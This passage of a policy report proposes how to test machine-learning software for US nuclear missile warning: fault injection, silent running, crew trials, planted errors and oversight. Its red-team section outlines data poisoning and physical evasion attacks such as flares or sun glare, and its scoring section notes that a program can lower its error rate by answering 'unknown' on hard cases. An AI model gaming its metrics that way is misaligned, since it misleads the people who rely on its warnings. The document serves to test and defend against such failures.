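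### Deliberate faults on a separate copy

Next, engineers introduce faults into a separate copy of the warning system. They could turn zeros into twos, as a faulty chip did in 1980, or feed exercise data into the live display. They could also freeze a radar's output, set one clock 30 seconds wrong, or mark a damaged sensor as healthy.

Testers should introduce every fault at least twice, once with quiet data and once during a simulated attack. The software should report the fault both times, but report an attack only during the simulated one. The attack runs are needed because software that labels every anomaly a malfunction would do very well in the quiet runs but miss the attacks.

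Engineers can't test every combination of component states. A system with 20 components, each of which can be working, dead or sending wrong data, has about 3.5 billion possible states. About 20 well-chosen runs can include every pairing of states for every two components. This is a form of combinatorial testing, which the Department of Defense recommends along with fuzz testing, in which software generates random and unexpected inputs. These runs would still miss a failure that needs three simultaneous faults.

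This stage should also test shutting the software off. Under the rules Hayes quotes, a theater warning unit that is sending false data must stop, if necessary by disabling its own transmission system. Testers can time how long a crew takes to disconnect the new software and return to the old version.

This stage measures the share of faults the program identifies, the number of simulated attacks it wrongly dismisses, and the time to recover. A pass would justify running the program alongside the live system, with no outgoing connection. The test would not cover faults that nobody thought to try, or differences between the copy and the live system.

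### Silent running

The program then runs on live data and writes its output to a sealed log. Crews keep using the existing system and don't see the output.

The Air Force's 2016 test of new SBIRS ground software came close to a silent parallel run. According to DOT&E, the test lasted from June 12 to August 30 and coincided with a trial period of operational use. The new software therefore ran in parallel with the old, but not necessarily silently.

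An 80-day test would produce about 17,000 cases at 6,500 potential events a month, which is enough to find crashes, delays and common errors. But 80 days without a false attack warning would rule out only false-warning rates above about 14 a year. The test should last at least a full year because the angle of sunlight on clouds changes with the seasons.

When the program and the crew disagree, a panel should later decide which answer was right without knowing which one came from the program. The panel should also review a random sample of cases where the two agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

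The plan has to specify what happens if the program reports an attack and the crew doesn't. Even then, the log should stay sealed until the panel reviews it. The crew already has the sensor data, and an alarm from unproven software would add confusion at a critical moment.

A pass would support claims about error rates with current sensors in ordinary conditions, and would justify showing launch detections to crews as advice. It can't show how the advice would affect the crews.

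### Crews alone, software alone and both

In the central comparison, crews alone, software alone and crews using the software all assess the same cases. A fourth group, made up of crews, should use the simple rule instead of the software. If they do as well as the crews using the software, there is no reason to accept the extra risks of machine learning.

Testers could study launch detection during real shifts. They would randomly choose whether the crew on each shift sees the program's output, the rule's output, or neither. The program would still silently rate every track, providing results for the software alone. Crews would record their own rating before seeing any advice, so testers could count how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it caused one.

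Different shifts would see different tracks, so for an exact comparison, several crews would also need to work separately through the same recorded shifts. Because those crews would know they were being tested, testers should look for results that hold both on recorded shifts and in daily work.

The main measures are misses, false reports and the time to a first rating. The manual adds useful questions about the pairing, such as whether users can predict what the software will do and recognize when it is operating outside the conditions it was built for.

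For attack assessment, crews would have to work on simulated alarms. Testers can score whether a crew notices that the radars show nothing or that two command posts have different numbers, because those questions have correct answers. But they can't score a judgment about the enemy's intentions, because they invented the scenario. A pass could therefore justify using the software to flag bad data, but not to advise on whether an attack is deliberate.

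### Planted errors

After crews have used the software for some months, testers should alter some of its outputs and count how many of the alterations the crews catch. This measures overtrust directly. Testers should repeat the test several times, because crews may check less carefully after a year of correct outputs than after a month.

The planted errors have to be rare, or crews will become unusually wary. The test would need about 100 of them to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share that crews catch. At one per thousand outputs and 217 tracks a day, planting that many would take about 15 months.

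Planting a false missile in a live warning center would risk repeating the false alarm of November 1979, so testers should plant that kind of error only on the separate copy. In live work, they could mislabel an announced satellite launch as a wildfire and see whether the crew corrects it. A safety officer who knew about the planted error would stand by to correct the report.

If crews catch most of the planted errors, they can probably serve as a check on the program in routine launch detection. The result would be much weaker evidence of how they would perform in a crisis, when they would have less time and more reason to believe an alarm.

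### Independent attempts to break the system

A separate team should try to make the program fail. The manual requires attacks on the AI, including data poisoning, which corrupts the training data, and evasion, which uses inputs designed to fool the finished program. In 2021, Hruby and Miller called for rigorous tests against such attacks before any use in nuclear systems and continuous checks afterward. They warned that the methods for testing military AI were still at a very early stage.

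One group of testers should try to fool the system using its code and training data, as a spy might, and another using only what an enemy could learn from outside. Their tricks have to be physically possible, such as lighting flares or timing a launch to coincide with sun glare, because changing a few numbers in a file proves little about real sensors.

The search for security weaknesses should come before the simulated attack on the system. After the 2016 SBIRS test, DOT&E advised the Air Force to do this search together with the testers, early enough to fix the weaknesses before the attack. Testers should then measure how much time and access the attacking team needs to cause a miss or a false attack warning. If the team finds no way to do so, a different team or one with a larger budget still might. Testers should include any trick that works in all later replays.

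| Stage | What a pass supports for launch detection | What a pass supports for attack assessment | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Error rates on launches like the recorded ones | No frequent false attack warnings on past data | New missiles, mass raids, recognition of a real attack |
| Deliberate faults | Detection continues through the faults tried | The program separates those faults from simulated attacks | Faults nobody tried; differences between the copy and the live system |
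| Silent running | Error rates on current sensors | After one clean year, fewer than about three false attack warnings a year | Rarer false warnings; effects on crews |
| Crews, software and both | Crews do better with the program than without it or with a simple rule | Crews notice bad data sooner | Judgment of intent; behavior in a real alarm |
| Planted errors | Crews catch a known share of routine errors | Crews catch errors in simulated alarms | Overtrust in a crisis |
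| Attempts to break it | One team found no usable trick | One team could not trigger a false attack warning or hide a simulated attack | Tricks that a stronger enemy would find |

### Scoring "unknown"

A detection program that can answer "unknown" may achieve a low error rate by giving that answer in the hard cases. Evaluators should therefore report how many cases it classifies as well as its error rate on those, and then track what happens when the unknown cases go to whoever has to deal with them.

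Suppose Program A classifies all of 1,000 real launches and misses 10. Program B classifies 900 of them, misses 1, and labels the other 100 "unknown." On the launches it classifies, B's miss rate is about a ninth of A's. B's overall miss rate depends on what happens to the unknowns.

| Program | Missed by the program | Missed among the unknowns | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | None | 10 |
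| B, if the crew misses 5% of the unknowns | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| B, if the crew misses 10% of the unknowns | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| B, if the system discards the unknowns | 1 | 100 | 101 |

The written claim should also limit how many unknowns the program may produce in any five minutes, since a crew that can handle 3 may not handle 120. In attack assessment, testers should count an "unknown" at the deadline as a miss if nobody else reports the attack, because it has the same effect as silence.

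### When an update restarts testing

The evidence from each stage applies only to the version tested. The manual requires program managers to say in advance which changes will trigger new tests, and it lists new sensors and data feeds among the reasons to retest. It also warns that training on the same data twice can produce different models, so even routine retraining creates a new program.

Restarting everything after each small change would mean that testing never ended. A workable policy might be:

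- After a change to the threshold alone, evaluators rescore the old logs and repeat the crew tests.
- After a repair outside the classifier, they run the old and new versions on the same recordings and investigate every difference.
- After retraining, they repeat the replay on fresh recordings, the fault tests, the attempts to break the program and a period of silent running.
- After a new type of sensor is connected, they start again from the beginning.

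The approved version should stay in service until its replacement passes.

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon is now called, ordered that its forces be able to use the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves no time for a year of silent running. DIU also wants its missile-threat software to update models of weapons' performance in real time. For strategic warning, engineers would have to freeze those models between approvals, or untested versions would soon replace the tested one.

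The January strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid use of AI and sets up a board that can waive requirements not written into law. The stated reason is that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." This is a weak argument for strategic warning, where the existing system works and a mistake could start a nuclear war, though it may be true of software for planning supplies. Whether the board has waived any tests for warning software is not public.

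In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) support removing many of the old barriers but find that the Pentagon has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts. They note that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, made the reliability and control of AI one of its four pillars but did not name an office to ensure it or direct money to the work. The rules may soon change again, because the Pentagon planned as of March to revise its weapons testing policies by the end of 2026, according to GAO.

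### Who could judge secret results

Outsiders can't check a test whose data are secret. DOT&E's full report on the 2016 SBIRS test was to be classified, so the public knows how the test was done but not how well the software performed.

STRATCOM already certifies the satellite data that enter the strategic and theater warning systems, according to Hayes, and boards control changes to the equipment and procedures. Testing should build on this process, and a new classifier should need its own certificate. But STRATCOM also depends on the warnings, and the Space Force buys and operates much of the equipment, so neither should be the only judge of the classifier.

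DOT&E is a better candidate because it is independent of the services that buy weapons. A small panel of outside specialists with security clearances could work with it to choose the held-back recordings and settle disputed labels. The panel should include people who know machine learning and people who have run a warning shift, since few people have both kinds of experience.

Some checks could be public even if the data stayed secret. Before testing began, the panel could publish a cryptographic hash of the written plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single letter of the plan. An inspector with clearance could later use the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten the claim to fit the results. The panel could also publish the number of trials and whether the program passed, but withhold the exact error rates that might help an attacker.

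A fail-safe review is a broader check, a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how a country's nuclear systems could fail through accident, error or unauthorized use. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), called in September for a new generation of these reviews that takes AI into account. Its main reason is that earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that testers can validate them adequately, and AI may undermine both.

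US law required one such review, which ended in 2024 and went to Congress as a briefing, according to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. That was before the January 2026 strategy and current models. A new review could examine whether the test program was sound, including who chose the data and which requirements the Pentagon had waived. It could not replace the tests, because reviewers can't measure a classifier's miss rate by reading documents.

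Other countries could do the same without a treaty, since each can review its own systems. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* describes workshops on such reviews with nongovernmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and the United Kingdom. In February 2026, the European Leadership Network published a joint statement warning that using AI in attack warning could increase the risk of nuclear use.

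### A moratorium or limited use

Saltini wants all nine nuclear-armed states to keep neural networks out of critical nuclear command systems until the states agree on robust criteria for using the networks, or until the networks become much more reliable and easier to interpret. The moratorium would not affect the older rule-based software.

The test program gives this proposal some support. Even a machine learning system that passed every stage would have an unknown miss rate for a real attack, and a simple rule would have identified several of the famous false alarms as false. Waiting therefore loses little in attack assessment, while a bad system could do enormous harm.

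Saltini cites the 1992 American moratorium on nuclear tests as a precedent. It led laboratories to rely more on simulation and experiments without nuclear explosions. Similarly, developers could continue with replay, fault tests and silent running during a ban on operational use. But the ban would be harder to verify, because other countries can detect a nuclear explosion with seismometers but have no comparable way to detect a neural network inside a warning center. A ban might also require removing software already in use, since the developer of the Space Force's new ground system advertises machine learning throughout it.

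Waiting would do more harm in launch detection, where crews have too many false tracks and testers have real launches to work with. NTI (2025) lists better confidence in warnings as one of AI's opportunities. Falcone favors careful adoption partly because a badly chosen use could discredit a capable technology. Limited use also lets testers learn how crews respond to the software, which they can't do during silent running because crews don't see its output.

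The safest limited use during testing would let the program draw attention to a track but never hide one. It could move likely missiles to the top of the list, or report that a radar should have detected something by now. It could not delete a track, raise an alert level or send a message outside the warning center. Simple software separate from the classifier should enforce those limits. The Arms Control Association has proposed that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on similar automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.
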